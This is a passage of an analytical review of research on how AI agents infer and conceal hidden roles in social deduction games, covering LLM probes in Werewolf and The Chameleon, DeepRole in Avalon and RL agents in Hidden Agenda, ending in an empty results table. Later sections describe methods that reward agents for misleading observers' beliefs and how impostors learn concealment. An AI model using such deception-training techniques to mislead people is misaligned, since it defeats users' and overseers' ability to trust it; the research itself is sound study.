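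After a message from an accuser whom the model trusted, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was really on the village side and by 0.96 if he was a werewolf. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to consider that a trusted player may be lying. But an ideal reasoner can't see the accuser's role either. If it trusted both accusers equally and neither message revealed which accuser was lying, its suspicion would also change by the same amount in both cases. The responses to distrusted accusers are better evidence of a weakness, because on average the models still became more suspicious of the accused. In models of 30 billion parameters or more, an accusation from a distrusted werewolf lowered suspicion of its target slightly, by 0.12 points. Each model saw its own earlier rating when it reported the change, which may have anchored its answer.

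### What the network contains

An agent without language can't answer questions, but researchers can add an output to its network and train it to predict the other players' roles, as with the role-prediction loss in Hidden Agenda, a hidden-role game played without words. They can score these predictions like any other belief. A good score shows that the agent's observations contain enough evidence to work out the roles. But the output was trained on the true roles, so the agent might not have learned to infer them if it had been trained only to win. Its actions also may not depend on the predictions.

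A probe reads an agent's internal state without changing the agent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied probes to three open-weight models that played several games, including a hidden-role game called The Chameleon. Everyone except the chameleon knows a secret word, each player gives a one-word clue, and the players then vote on who was bluffing. The researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers of a network, just before each model chose its action. They trained linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of these numbers, to identify the chameleon, and tested them on games not used in training. The probes did better than random guessing, always giving the most common answer, or asking the models the same question in words.

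Because a probe is trained, it might compute an answer that the model never computed. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of probe directly on the facts in the prompt. In their two-player matrix games, where both players choose A or B and a table gives the payoffs, this probe identified the opponent's type at near-chance accuracy. The models had therefore already done some of the inference that the activation probes detected.

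The same experiments tested whether beliefs changed correctly as evidence arrived. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence should change the log odds between two possibilities by the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the correlation between these ideal changes and the changes their probes detected. In The Chameleon, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by the third turn. In the matrix games, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first but later too small. An agent can thus hold a fairly accurate belief at one moment and still be poor at belief tracking.

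A probe may decode information that the agent doesn't use. For example, a network may retain a trace of who the werewolf is because it has processed the conversation, but choose its vote on other grounds. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers can alter the activations in the direction that the probe links to a different belief and see whether the action changes. When Sobotka and colleagues did this in the matrix games, the models' choices moved towards ones that fitted the new belief in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In The Chameleon the effect was no better than chance, although they suspect that they had used a poor direction for the secret word. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found two features inside a model that were good at detecting deception, but changing them did not make the model lie less.

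A simpler intervention is to write a belief into the agent's prompt. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, this changed the models' actions far more than it improved their results. Yet in about 95 per cent of the matrix games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief decoded from its own activations.

### An audit of 1,080 Werewolf games

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put beliefs into the prompts of Werewolf players. Each game had nine players, all run on the same DeepSeek model. The roles were three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a hunter and a witch. The hunter may shoot someone when he dies, and the witch can save the werewolves' victim or poison a player. The game program passed each agent only what its role was allowed to see.

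A separate program, the belief layer, kept a set of role probabilities for each agent and revised them after claims, votes, deaths and other events. For each player and role it used the rule

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + w × d × c

where logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight w says how much this kind of event matters, d says whether it points towards or away from the role, and c says how credible the observer finds its source. Suppose a player has a probability of 0.375 of being a werewolf and somebody accuses him, with w × d equal to 1. If c is 0.5, the probability rises to about 0.50. If c is 0.1, it rises only to 0.40. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the logarithm of the Bayes factor as the added term, but Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand and claim no accuracy for them.

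In the main comparison, each of 200 seeds (starting numbers for a program's random choices) was played twice, once with beliefs in every agent's prompt and once without. The prompts summarised the beliefs, for instance by listing the top suspects, and told agents to treat them as a subjective signal. The good side won 20.5 per cent of games without beliefs and 39.0 per cent with them. It won only with beliefs on 58 seeds and only without them on 21. Chance would produce such an imbalance less than once in a thousand times. The rest of the 1,080 games tested variations.

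| Who saw beliefs | Games | Good side won | Top suspect was a werewolf | Action matched top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 | – | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 0.390 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Good side only | 150 | 0.253 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Everyone, simpler update rule | 120 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Everyone, follow beliefs if confident | 80 | 0.412 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
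| Everyone, stronger instruction to follow | 80 | 0.362 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Everyone, many games run at once | 100 | 0.300 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

The results don't fit the obvious explanation that the beliefs told villagers whom to vote for. Agents' actions matched their top suspect only 21 per cent of the time, and the good side won more often when only the werewolves had beliefs than when only the good side did.

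The 21 per cent is low partly because it mixes the two sides. A werewolf's top suspect is usually its own partner, whom it has little reason to attack. Actions matched the top suspect 9 per cent of the time when only the werewolves had beliefs, and 37 per cent when only the good side had them. Mixing the sides also makes the beliefs look more accurate. The top suspect was a werewolf 69 per cent of the time overall, but only 49 per cent when only the good side had beliefs, compared with roughly 37.5 per cent for a random pick. An agent might also use the list without attacking the first name on it, for example by sparing the players at the bottom, so Gao and colleagues treat 21 per cent as a lower bound on how much the beliefs mattered.

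The order of the two one-sided arms is also uncertain. The good side won 38 of 150 games in one and 47 of 150 in the other, a difference that could easily be luck. Beliefs for the good side alone raised its win rate by only 5 points, compared with 18.5 when the werewolves had them too, so much of the larger gain may have come from werewolves playing worse rather than from the good side playing better. Werewolves already know who the werewolves are, so the list is of little use to them, but it may have changed their play in some way unrelated to its content.

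The comparison without beliefs is also flawed, because Gao and colleagues deleted the beliefs from a prompt written around them and left the rest in place. The agents may have played worse with this prompt than they would have with an ordinary Werewolf prompt, in which case part of the win rate's rise from 20.5 to 39 per cent only made up for that handicap. The researchers suggest two helpful experiments that they have not yet run. One uses a prompt that never mentioned beliefs, and the other keeps the belief section but shuffles its contents. If shuffled beliefs raised the win rate as much as real ones, the information in the beliefs could not be the cause.

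One change in behaviour is consistent with the beliefs carrying useful information. Witches poisoned 22 good players in 200 games without the beliefs and 4 with them, while the number of werewolves poisoned was 7 in both arms. But even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had turned a defeat into a victory, they would account for only about half of the 37 extra wins.

Telling agents to rely more heavily on the beliefs did not help. The stronger instruction raised the rate of matching actions from 25 to 28 per cent, and the good side won slightly less often, although 80 games per arm are too few to tell whether the instruction did harm. Gao and colleagues suggest that the top suspect often stood out too little to be worth following. They also repeated the main belief arm with 32 games running at once instead of 4, to check whether server load distorted the results. The model returned no errors,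 but the good side won 30 per cent of games instead of 39. That drop is half the size of the main effect and could be due to chance, so the smaller arms provide little evidence about why beliefs helped.

### A player who wants to be voted out

Another way to expose a shortcut is to change the rules so that it stops working. In ordinary Werewolf, suspicious behaviour points to only one side, so a player who votes against whoever seems most evasive can do as well as one who thinks about what each player wants. Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, calls this the cue-sufficiency problem. To make suspicious behaviour point to more than one side, Mittal adds a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote him out, in which case everyone else loses. The other nine players are six villagers, two werewolves and a doctor. There is no seer, because reliable checks would make suspicious behaviour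 matter less.

The villagers now have to decide whether a suspicious player is a werewolf, whom they should remove, or the Jester, whom they should leave alone. The werewolves have an easier problem because they know who both werewolves are. Any other suspicious player must be either the Jester or an unlucky innocent, and the more he seems to invite suspicion, the less they should want to vote for him. The prompts for both groups even included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

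Mittal ran 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, with one model playing all ten roles in each game. The Jester won 55 per cent of the games, the villagers 37 per cent and the werewolves 8 per cent. On the first day, werewolves voted against the Jester in 60 to 70 per cent of games when played by GPT-4.1, 30 to 40 per cent when played by Llama and 20 to 30 per cent when played by DeepSeek. A werewolf choosing at random among the eight non-werewolves would pick the Jester one time in eight. GPT-4.1's werewolves seem to have followed the same signs of suspicion as the other players, even though they had information that should have stopped them.

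GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games when Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager, but only 35 per cent of matched games with the Jester. The 11 wins suggest that voting against suspicious players is enough in the ordinary game, at least against these werewolves. The fall to 35 per cent is less clearly a failure of reasoning, because a third side that can win lowers everyone else's chances. A Jester who imitated a werewolf perfectly would also leave the villagers no evidence to reason from, like the perfectly imitative mafia of Braverman and colleagues.

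Mittal tested whether the public record distinguishes the Jester from a werewolf by having DeepSeek-V3.1 read the record of 54 finished games and name the hidden roles. It recognised the Jester 25.1 per cent of the time. Mittal counts 25 per cent as chance because there were four possible roles, and concludes that nothing in the record separated the two. But the roles are not equally common. A judge that knew its own role and picked the Jester at random from the other nine players would be right 11 per cent of the time. The proper comparison depends on how often DeepSeek used the label "Jester", so its score might be better than a base-rate guess. One model's failure to find a signal also doesn't prove that there was none.

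In half of the 60 games, the model playing the Jester could read lessons it had written after earlier games. DeepSeek's Jester won 7 games out of 10 with these notes and 3 without, Llama's won 6 with and 4 without, and GPT-4.1's won 6 with and 7 without. But each model's Jester had the same name in all these games, and other players might have learned to associate that name with the role. Mittal reran GPT-4.1 with the roles shuffled and about 30 games in each condition. This time, the notes raised the Jester's win rate from 62.5 to 93 per cent. The earlier GPT-4.1 games had therefore failed to show even the direction of the effect, either because there were too few of them or because the fixed names distorted the results. The werewolves still made their mistake after the roles were shuffled, voting against the Jester on the first day 93 per cent of the time in the games with notes.

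## Do agents trained without language learn who is who?

A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about Werewolf and Mafia before it plays. An agent that starts from random weights and doesn't use language knows only what it learns about roles in training or what its designers build in, and it can be hard to tell which of the two explains its play. The main experiments with such agents date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by current standards. Most researchers have since moved to agents that use language. For example, *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies discussion in Among Us, and *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports that extra training improved several large models' guesses about roles.

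### How DeepRole keeps track of roles

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, an agent that plays five-player Avalon with the Merlin and Assassin roles. It proposes teams, votes and plays mission cards, but it never sends chat messages and ignores those from other players.

DeepRole gives a probability to every complete assignment of roles. Any of the five players could be Merlin, any of the remaining four could be the Assassin, and any of the remaining three could be the other evil player. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 assignments, each with a starting probability of 1/60. The probabilities describe the view of an outsider who sees every public event but no role cards. A player can then discard the assignments that contradict its own card.

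If h is the public history of the game and r is an assignment, DeepRole calculates

P(r | h) ∝ P(r) × K(r, h) × L₁(r, h) × … × L₅(r, h)

The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each L is the probability that one of the five players would have acted as it did if r were true. K is 1 if r could have produced the history and 0 otherwise. Without K, this is Bayes' rule with one likelihood per player.

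DeepRole needs K because it calculates each player's likelihood separately. Suppose B and C go on the first mission and one fail card turns up. In an assignment where both are good, each must play success, so the program assumes each did and gives that play a likelihood of 1. The product of the players' likelihoods is positive, even though two success cards can't make a mission fail. K removes the 18 assignments in which B and C are both good, leaving 42. If A is an ordinary good player, 20 of those also fit A's own role. DeepRole uses similar logic to work out who played which card. In an assignment where B is evil and C is good, B must have played the fail card, so B's likelihood includes the chance that an evil player in B's position would sabotage the mission.

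DeepRole estimates that chance without using any record of how people play. It calculates how it would play each role and interprets the other players' actions as if they followed the same strategy. The calculation uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that had already produced strong poker programs. CFR starts with a rough strategy for every player in every role and improves all of them over many iterations.

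In an example with invented numbers, B is evil and on a mission. In the first round, B sabotages half the time. The program calculates that sabotage would give evil a 0.60 chance of winning and restraint a 0.50 chance, so B's mixture gives a 0.55 chance. B's regret for not always sabotaging is the difference between 0.60 and 0.55, which is 0.05, and in the second round B always sabotages. By then the other players' strategies have changed too, and restraint would give a 0.62 chance while sabotage gives 0.54. B now has a regret of 0.08 for restraint and still has 0.05 for sabotage, so in the third round it chooses between them in that proportion and holds back 62 per cent of the time. The final strategy is an average over many rounds. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each situation by how likely the other players were to bring it about, assuming that B had tried to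 get there.

The same process can teach Merlin to be careful, because the Assassin's guess is part of the game. If Merlin's votes give him away too often, he builds up regret for not having voted differently. CFR provably approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but that guarantee doesn't extend to five players, so Serrino and colleagues had to test whether the resulting strategy was good.

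### What the networks learned

Avalon has too many possible continuations for CFR to search to the end of the game. DeepRole therefore looks ahead only as far as the next team proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the position there. It has 45 of these networks, one for each combination of zero to two successful missions, zero to two failed missions and five proposal attempts. Each network takes the proposer's identity and the 60 probabilities as input and uses two hidden layers of 80 units each to compute the good side's chance of winning under each assignment. A fixed formula converts these chances into a value for each player, given what that player knows.

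Serrino and colleagues first trained the networks for the last stages of the game, where CFR can search to the end, and used the finished networks to evaluate positions one stage earlier. For each network they generated 120,000 positions with random beliefs, ran 1,500 rounds of CFR on each position, and trained the network to predict the results. This took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics processor.

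DeepRole's networks receive beliefs as an input and never learn to form them. The designers supplied the list of role assignments, the equal starting probabilities, the updating formula and the check for impossible assignments. Training affects the beliefs only indirectly, because the likelihoods come from a search that relies on the networks' estimates. *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance* (2022) reports the designers' claim that DeepRole has no built-in game knowledge. The claim is fair for tactics, since no one programmed in when to sabotage or whom to suspect. But the reasoning about roles is built in, so DeepRole can't show whether an agent would develop role beliefs through training alone.

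Serrino and colleagues' tests of DeepRole provide evidence that better beliefs help an agent win. They compared the full agent with two reduced versions. One had a less structured output layer in its networks, and the other had the same change but also lacked the check for impossible assignments. The version without the check was the weakest of the three. Since the two reduced versions differed only in the check, leaving impossible assignments in the beliefs seems to have made the agent play worse.

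### DeepRole against programs and people

Serrino and colleagues also compared DeepRole with five other programs by having each play with the same sets of four other players, in more than 20,000 simulated games per line-up. DeepRole usually won more often than the program it replaced, and always did when at least two of the other four players were also DeepRoles. One rival, LogicBot, keeps a list of the assignments that fit the known facts, picks one at random and acts as if it were true. Unlike DeepRole, it doesn't take into account how likely each assignment makes the other players' votes. DeepRole's advantage over LogicBot could come partly from using that evidence, but LogicBot is also crude in other ways. As an evil player, it proposes teams and guesses Merlin's identity at random.

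The tests with humans took place on ProAvalon.com, a website for Avalon players. People knew which players were bots and could chat freely. The table shows how often the fifth player won, depending on who the other four were.

| Other four players | Fifth player's side | DeepRole as fifth player | Human as fifth player |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | Good | 34.4% of 4,500 games | 25.6% of 856 games |
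| DeepRole | Evil | 65.6% of 3,000 games | 57.8% of 595 games |
| Human | Good | 51.4% of 37 games | 40.3% of 1,005 games |
| Human | Evil | 67.4% of 43 games | 59.7% of 670 games |

Serrino and colleagues conclude that DeepRole was both a better teammate and a better opponent than the human players, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Playing with four humans, DeepRole won 60 per cent of its games overall, while a human in the same position won 48.1 per cent. DeepRole played only 80 of these games and was evil in 43 of them, when 32 would be expected, which raised its win rate because evil players win more often. Weighting the two sides in their normal proportions lowers that rate to about 58 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for DeepRole's lead over the humans runs from roughly −2 to +21 percentage points.

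Enough games were played with four DeepRoles that luck can't explain the results. But the four bots interpret every action as if the player chose it the way DeepRole would, which is true of a fifth copy but not of a human. The human also can't explain his actions, because the bots don't read the chat. A skilled player could therefore do badly in these games for reasons unrelated to how well he works out roles.

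When DeepRole played all five roles, the good side won 34.4 per cent of games, about half the 66.7 per cent that Carminati and colleagues later computed for this version of Avalon when players can communicate privately. DeepRole can communicate only through its moves, so the gap doesn't measure how far it falls short of perfect play.

DeepRole's 60 probabilities allow a more direct check. When DeepRole played on the good side with four humans, the probability it gave to the true evil pair rose quickly from 1/6 towards 1 in games where three missions succeeded. In games where three missions failed, it had often not identified the pair. Part of this difference arises because a good side that knows whom to exclude is more likely to complete its missions.

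In another test, Serrino and colleagues fed DeepRole the records of games between humans, from the viewpoint of one good player. The probability it gave to the true pair again rose as the games went on. DeepRole had no influence on these games, so it couldn't have steered play into situations it understood. The updating formula therefore worked on human behaviour even though DeepRole had never trained on any. It is less clear how much DeepRole inferred from votes and proposals, since the mission cards alone would also have raised the probability. Comparing its beliefs with ones that used only the check for impossible assignments would show how much the votes and proposals added.

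Two games with commentary by human players suggest that DeepRole handled Merlin's problem too. In one, DeepRole played Merlin and repeatedly rejected teams with no evil players, which annoyed a human teammate who had worked out that the teams were safe. Serrino and colleagues think it did so to seem ignorant. In the other, a human Merlin kept proposing safe teams, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, correctly identified him. The researchers chose both games as illustrations, so the games don't show how often DeepRole plays this way.

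DeepRole's explicit beliefs also made it possible to add speech later. West and Fendt (2025), in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, added a program called Avalocution that turns DeepRole's probabilities into short remarks. A bot that is 91 per cent sure David is good may say "David is resistance", which requires 90 per cent confidence, but can't add "for sure", which requires 93. Evil bots disguise themselves by basing their remarks on what an ordinary good player would believe in their place, a method that West and Fendt designed and DeepRole did not learn.

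### Werewolf programs that learned to win

In *Application of Deep Q Network in Werewolf Game Agents* (2018), Wang and Kaneko trained a network of 393 artificial neurons to estimate how much reward each available action would eventually bring. Their agent used these estimates, rather than a built-in formula for beliefs, to decide whom to vote for and whom to target with a special power. After 500,000 games, it won more often than earlier learning agents and some entries from the AIWolf contest.

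Wang and Kaneko trained and tested the agent with the same group of players. The agent may have learned the quirks of those programs, such as a phrase that one of them used only as a werewolf, and that knowledge would be useless against other players. The agent might also have developed something like a probability for each role, but a win rate can't show whether it did.

Other researchers used a separate component to estimate roles. Hagiwara, Moustafa and Ito (2019), in *Using Q-learning and Estimation of Role in Werewolf Game*, used reinforcement learning to choose the agent's actions and naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats clues as independent, to estimate roles. Fukuda and Anada, in *An Agent for Werewolf Game using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to estimate all roles in a 15-player game from the conversation, and used its output in a second network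 that chose how to reply. *Werewolf Game Agent Using Q-learning and Estimation of Role* applied a similar combination to the werewolf's side in games of 11 and 15 players, and evaluated it by win rate. As with DeepRole, these agents had beliefs about roles because researchers designed them to.

An undated poster, Yamagata University's *人狼知能における役職推定* (role estimation in AIWolf), reports that a network trained on the logs of past games identified most roles with about 90 per cent accuracy. How good that is depends on the base rate. In a village of 15 with one seer, a program that answered "not the seer" for every player would be right 93 per cent of the time. The agent's contest results are more informative. It came second in an international AIWolf contest and had the best win rate of any team when playing an ordinary villager, a role with no private information.

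*RLupus* (2021) tested whether learners would invent a way to communicate. Its villagers learned by reinforcement, while its werewolves followed fixed scripts. Before voting, players could send signals with no preset meaning. The villagers won more often with the signals than without, but the experiments did not measure their beliefs about roles or establish what the signals meant.

A follow-up, *Emergent Password Signalling in the Game of Werewolf* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2022), suggests one possible explanation. Its agents exchanged several rounds of signals and settled on a one-word vocabulary, which worked as a password. Anyone who failed to use it correctly was a werewolf. Werewolves with fixed scripts can't learn a password, just like the evil players in Carminati and colleagues' example. A password lets villagers identify the werewolves without interpreting motives or weighing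 conflicting evidence, but the method fails as soon as a werewolf learns the word.

### Hidden Agenda

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing whether a network can learn role beliefs for itself. Its game takes place on a two-dimensional map, like Rescue the General, which other researchers built to study learned deception. Four Crewmates collect fuel cells and carry them to the middle of a spaceship. One Impostor tries to stop them with a short-range beam that freezes a player for the rest of the game. Each agent sees only a small area, mostly in front of it.

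A vote begins when a Crewmate sees someone else being frozen, or after 200 time steps without a vote. For 25 steps, players can only vote or abstain, and everyone can see how the others voted one step earlier. Votes are the only explicit means of communication. A player named in at least half of the final votes goes to jail. The Crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the Impostor, and the Impostor wins when only one Crewmate remains active. The agents received a reward of 4 for winning and −4 for losing, plus small rewards during the game for actions such as picking up fuel or freezing a Crewmate.

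Kopparapu and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The standard one was an actor-critic, in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how well the game is going. Training makes an action more likely if the game then goes better than the critic estimated. The network also has a recurrent state, a set of numbers it carries from step to step as memory.

The modified agent had two additions, both used only during training. Its critic received the true roles of all players and their distances from the agent, and a small extra network predicted every player's role from the recurrent state. Unlike with a probe, training also adjusted the agent's memory to reduce the prediction error, which pushed the agent to store information about roles. In evaluation games, the actor had only its own observations and memory.

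The researchers trained each kind of agent ten times, for a billion time steps per run. With the modified agent, the Crewmates ended up winning mainly by voting out the Impostor in three runs and mainly by delivering fuel in two. In the other five, the Impostor ended up winning by freezing the Crewmates. The Impostor also ended up winning this way in all ten runs with the standard agent. Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria, but say they don't mean Nash equilibria. Once one team starts winning quickly, the other gets too little useful feedback to learn how to counter it, so the pattern persists.

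### Did predicting roles make the difference?

Something about the modified agent probably helped the Crewmates, who won in five runs out of ten with the modifications and in none without them. If the modifications had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. This result does not establish that the prediction loss helped by teaching the Crewmates who the Impostor was.

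That something could have been the critic. A critic that isn't given the roles can't distinguish a harmless colleague approaching a Crewmate from the Impostor, so its estimates will often be wrong and training will strengthen or weaken actions partly by accident. A critic that is given the roles and distances provides a more reliable signal, which could teach Crewmates to collect fuel and keep their distance from others even if their memory of roles didn't improve. Kopparapu and colleagues added this information to reduce the noise in training, but they tested it only in combination with the role-prediction loss. To separate the two effects, they would need one group of runs with only the better-informed critic and another with only the role-prediction loss.

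The prediction errors over the course of training are also ambiguous. In the runs that Crewmates came to win, the errors fell sharply early on, which fits the idea that learning to recognise the Impostor gave the Crewmates a lasting lead. But an Impostor that happened to learn slowly would also have produced this pattern, because it would have been easier both to recognise and to beat.

By the end of training, the Crewmates' role-prediction errors were similar in all three outcomes, whether they were winning or losing. Kopparapu and colleagues suggest that the Impostors had become better at the game by then. The five runs that the Impostor won also included the prediction loss. Storing information about roles may have helped, but it wasn't enough to decide the outcome.

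The standard agents' results also don't show whether training to win is enough to produce beliefs about roles. Their Crewmates lost, but more of their games ended in votes than in the modified agent's runs that Impostors dominated, and some of those votes caught the Impostor. The standard agents may have held information about roles in memory but used it badly. Kopparapu and colleagues could have checked for this information by training a probe on the agents' recurrent states.

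Even the modified agents may have needed little inference. In each run, the same agent was always the Impostor and the other four were always Crewmates, although the colours of their characters changed from game to game. The Crewmates could therefore learn to recognise the Impostor by its habits. Also, only the Impostor can fire the beam, so a Crewmate who sees an agent fire it knows that agent is the Impostor.

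The clearest signs of coordination come from the runs that Crewmates won by delivering fuel. Over ten games, the Crewmates tended to move in two pairs, and the members of a pair tended to vote alike. Human players of Among Us use a similar buddy system to protect each other and provide a witness. But two agents who stay together also see the same events, so they could vote alike even if neither considered the other's vote.

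In one recorded game, the Impostor, in orange, stayed close to a pink Crewmate and tried to freeze it, but missed. Most of the votes that followed went to those two players, and the group jailed the pink Crewmate. The Impostor then followed a green Crewmate and missed again. This time the green Crewmate voted for the Impostor at nearly every step, a purple Crewmate eventually switched its vote to the Impostor too, and the Crewmates won. The purple Crewmate may have taken the green one's persistence as evidence. The green Crewmate had a much simpler task, since it only had to remember the colour of the player who had just fired at it.

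## Does reward for winning teach agents to deceive?

In some Hidden Agenda runs, the Impostor learned to freeze only Crewmates who were alone. The rules made this worthwhile because a witnessed attack led straight to a vote. The Impostor seems to have learned this kind of concealment even though Kopparapu and colleagues gave it no reward for staying hidden.

The Impostor may have learned to wait until its target was alone without representing what the Crewmates believed. It only needed to find that votes tend to follow attacks near other players. The Impostor's own votes are just as hard to interpret. In the recorded game where the green Crewmate voted for it at nearly every step, the Impostor first voted for the green Crewmate, then switched to a blue one who was wasting votes on a player already in jail. This could have been an attempt to redirect suspicion, but nobody measured whether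 it changed any Crewmate's beliefs.

### Rescue the General

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) measured such beliefs and also tried rewarding agents for misleading others. They built a game called Rescue the General, in which four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to kill him first, and one green player is neutral. The blue players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side.

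The game has no speech. In the version that Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) later used in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, each player sees only its surroundings on a map of 32 by 32 squares. Players can move, shoot and interact with nearby objects, and a player next to a dead body can call a vote.

Aitchison and colleagues trained agents under two conditions, with four runs of each. In one, the agents received only the game's own reward. In the other, a red agent also received a bonus for actions that should make blue agents less likely to believe it was red. The researchers called this method Bayesian belief manipulation.

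### A bonus for misleading an observer

Suppose a blue player is watching red and gives it a probability of 0.2 of being red, 0.6 of being blue and 0.2 of being green. If red takes action a, the bonus depends on the ratio

ρ = P(a | red) / [0.2 × P(a | red) + 0.6 × P(a | blue) + 0.2 × P(a | green)]

The numerator of ρ is the probability that a player with red's true role would take the action. The denominator is the average probability over all three roles, weighted by the observer's current belief. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new belief that the player is red is the old belief times ρ. The bonus is −ln ρ, so it is positive when the action lowers the observer's suspicion and negative when the action raises it.

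The table works this out for three possible actions, with invented probabilities.

| Action | P if red | P if blue | P if green | ρ | New belief in red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase a blue player | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.60 | −1.10 |
| Stay with the group | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.06 | +1.22 |
| Wander off | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.13 | +0.43 |

If red chooses these actions at the rates in the table, its average bonus is 0.6 × (−1.10) + 0.1 × 1.22 + 0.3 × 0.43, or about −0.41. Staying with the group earns a large bonus only because red rarely does it. If the observer understands red's policy, that bonus shrinks as red stays with the group more often.

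The average can't rise above zero as long as the observer has a correct model of red's behaviour. Red reaches zero by choosing actions in the same proportions as the other roles do, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each of them is. In this example, red would have to chase blue players 10 per cent of the time instead of 60. Its actions would then reveal nothing about its role, and the observer's belief would stay at 0.2. Against a well-informed observer, the bonus therefore teaches red to imitate the other players, as the mafia does in Braverman and colleagues' model.

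Red can do better if the observer doesn't know everything red has seen. Suppose red notices the general and walks past him. A blue player who saw the general would have stopped to rescue him, so walking past is incriminating only if the observer thinks red saw him. To calculate ρ, red therefore needs to estimate what the observer thinks red can see and how strongly the observer suspects red. The second estimate is a second-order belief.

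The agents learned to predict the observer's view through supervised learning, which corrects a network's predictions against known answers, rather than through playing to win. The researchers gave the network an additional output for these predictions. According to Sane and colleagues, this output learned from the observers' own observations, which were available to the training program but not to red. The designers also supplied Bayes' rule and each role's policy. As with DeepRole, much of the reasoning about beliefs was built in, and the agents had to learn through training how to act on it.

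### Ignorant or misled?

Blue players gave the true role an average probability of 0.707 against red agents trained without the bonus and 0.617 against those trained with it. Aitchison and colleagues put the base-rate guess at 0.659, so the bonus seemed to make blue players worse at identifying roles than a player who had not watched the game.

That comparison could separate deception from concealment. If red only hid its role, blue's beliefs should fall back to the base rate. To push them below it, red would have to make blue believe something false. But the base rate, 0.659, lies inside the 95 per cent confidence intervals for both averages, so neither group of blue players was clearly better or worse than it.

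The published base rate is also hard to reproduce from the team sizes. A blue player who knows only that there are four blue players, one red and one green should give each of the other five a 0.6 probability of being blue and 0.2 each of being red or green. It would then assign an average probability of 0.44 to their true roles, or 0.53 if its own role is included. A geometric mean would be lower still. The published figure may rely on extra information or a different way of averaging. If one of the lower figures is the right comparison, even the blue players facing the bonus-trained red agents did better than guessing.

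The bonus did little to help red win. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, which is still very poor. Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, but green did, although it had no bonus in either condition.

### Why didn't red learn it from winning?

Deception may have been of little use in this game, since red's score rose by only 1.5 points even though blue knew less about the players' roles. In that case, an agent that ignored deception and concentrated on reaching the general first would have lost very little. But the score may understate the value of deception, because red was also trying to earn the bonus, and some of the actions that made it look innocent may have delayed the attack it needed to win.

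It's also possible that deception would have helped red win but was too hard to discover. Red would need to act harmlessly for many steps before benefiting from blue's trust, and random exploration rarely produces such a long sequence. Looking innocent also helps red only once blue acts on its suspicions, and early in training blue doesn't yet know which behaviour is suspicious. By the time blue has learned to respond, red may have settled into a different strategy.

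Green's behaviour is some evidence that these agents can discover deception through ordinary reward. But green is a neutral player, and its own interests may often lead it to move like a blue player. Blue would then mistake it for one even if green gained nothing from the mistake. Under the definition used here, green's behaviour is deception only if training reinforced it because it misled blue. The researchers could test this by letting blue see green's role and then training the agents further. If green stopped acting like a blue player, blue's false belief was probably part of the reason for green's earlier behaviour.

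A different experiment would help explain red's failure. Researchers could train red with the bonus, then remove it and continue training with the game's reward alone. If red kept deceiving blue and won more often than agents that never had the bonus, it probably failed originally because deception was hard to discover. If the deception faded, it probably earned too little reward for red to keep doing it.

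Four runs per condition are too few for firm conclusions, and red knew how every role's policy worked, an advantage it wouldn't have among strangers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the bonus as a case study and argues that the method is limited to small groups because it requires discrete actions and observable beliefs. The lack of speech is another limitation, since red couldn't make false accusations or try to influence a vote by arguing, as trained language models can.

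### A later test of the same bonus

Sane and colleagues retested the deception bonus in 2026 and found that agents with it won less often than agents without it. They tested agents in Rescue the General, in a five-player version of Avalon without Merlin, and in a coin-collecting game in which red is secretly either selfish or altruistic. All the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Some also had the bonus, and others used a new method called D-BOS.

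D-BOS estimates how an agent's actions will change each observer's beliefs over the next k steps, and a separate network predicts how much ordinary game reward those beliefs will lead to. Training then favours actions that produce beliefs predicted to lead to more reward, without instructing the agent to deceive. An agent might hide its role from an opponent or reveal it to an ally, depending on which helps it win. In a more elaborate version, the agent predicts each observer's view separately instead of using its own view as a substitute for all of them.

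| Training method | Rescue the General: red's win rate | Avalon: evil's win rate | Coin game: red's score |
|---|---|---|---|
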